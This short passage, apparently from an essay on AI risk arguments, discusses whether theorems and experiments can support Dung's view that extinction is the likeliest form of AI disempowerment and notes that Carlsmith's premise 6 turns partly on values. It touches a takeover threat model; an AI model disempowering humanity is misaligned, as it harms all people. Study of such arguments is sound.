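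The theorems and experiments also cannot establish Dung's view that extinction is the most likely form of disempowerment, because that depends on what an AI would do with people once it no longer needed them. Carlsmith's premise 6, that such disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, depends partly on what makes a future good, so people could agree on everything that would happen and still disagree about the premise.
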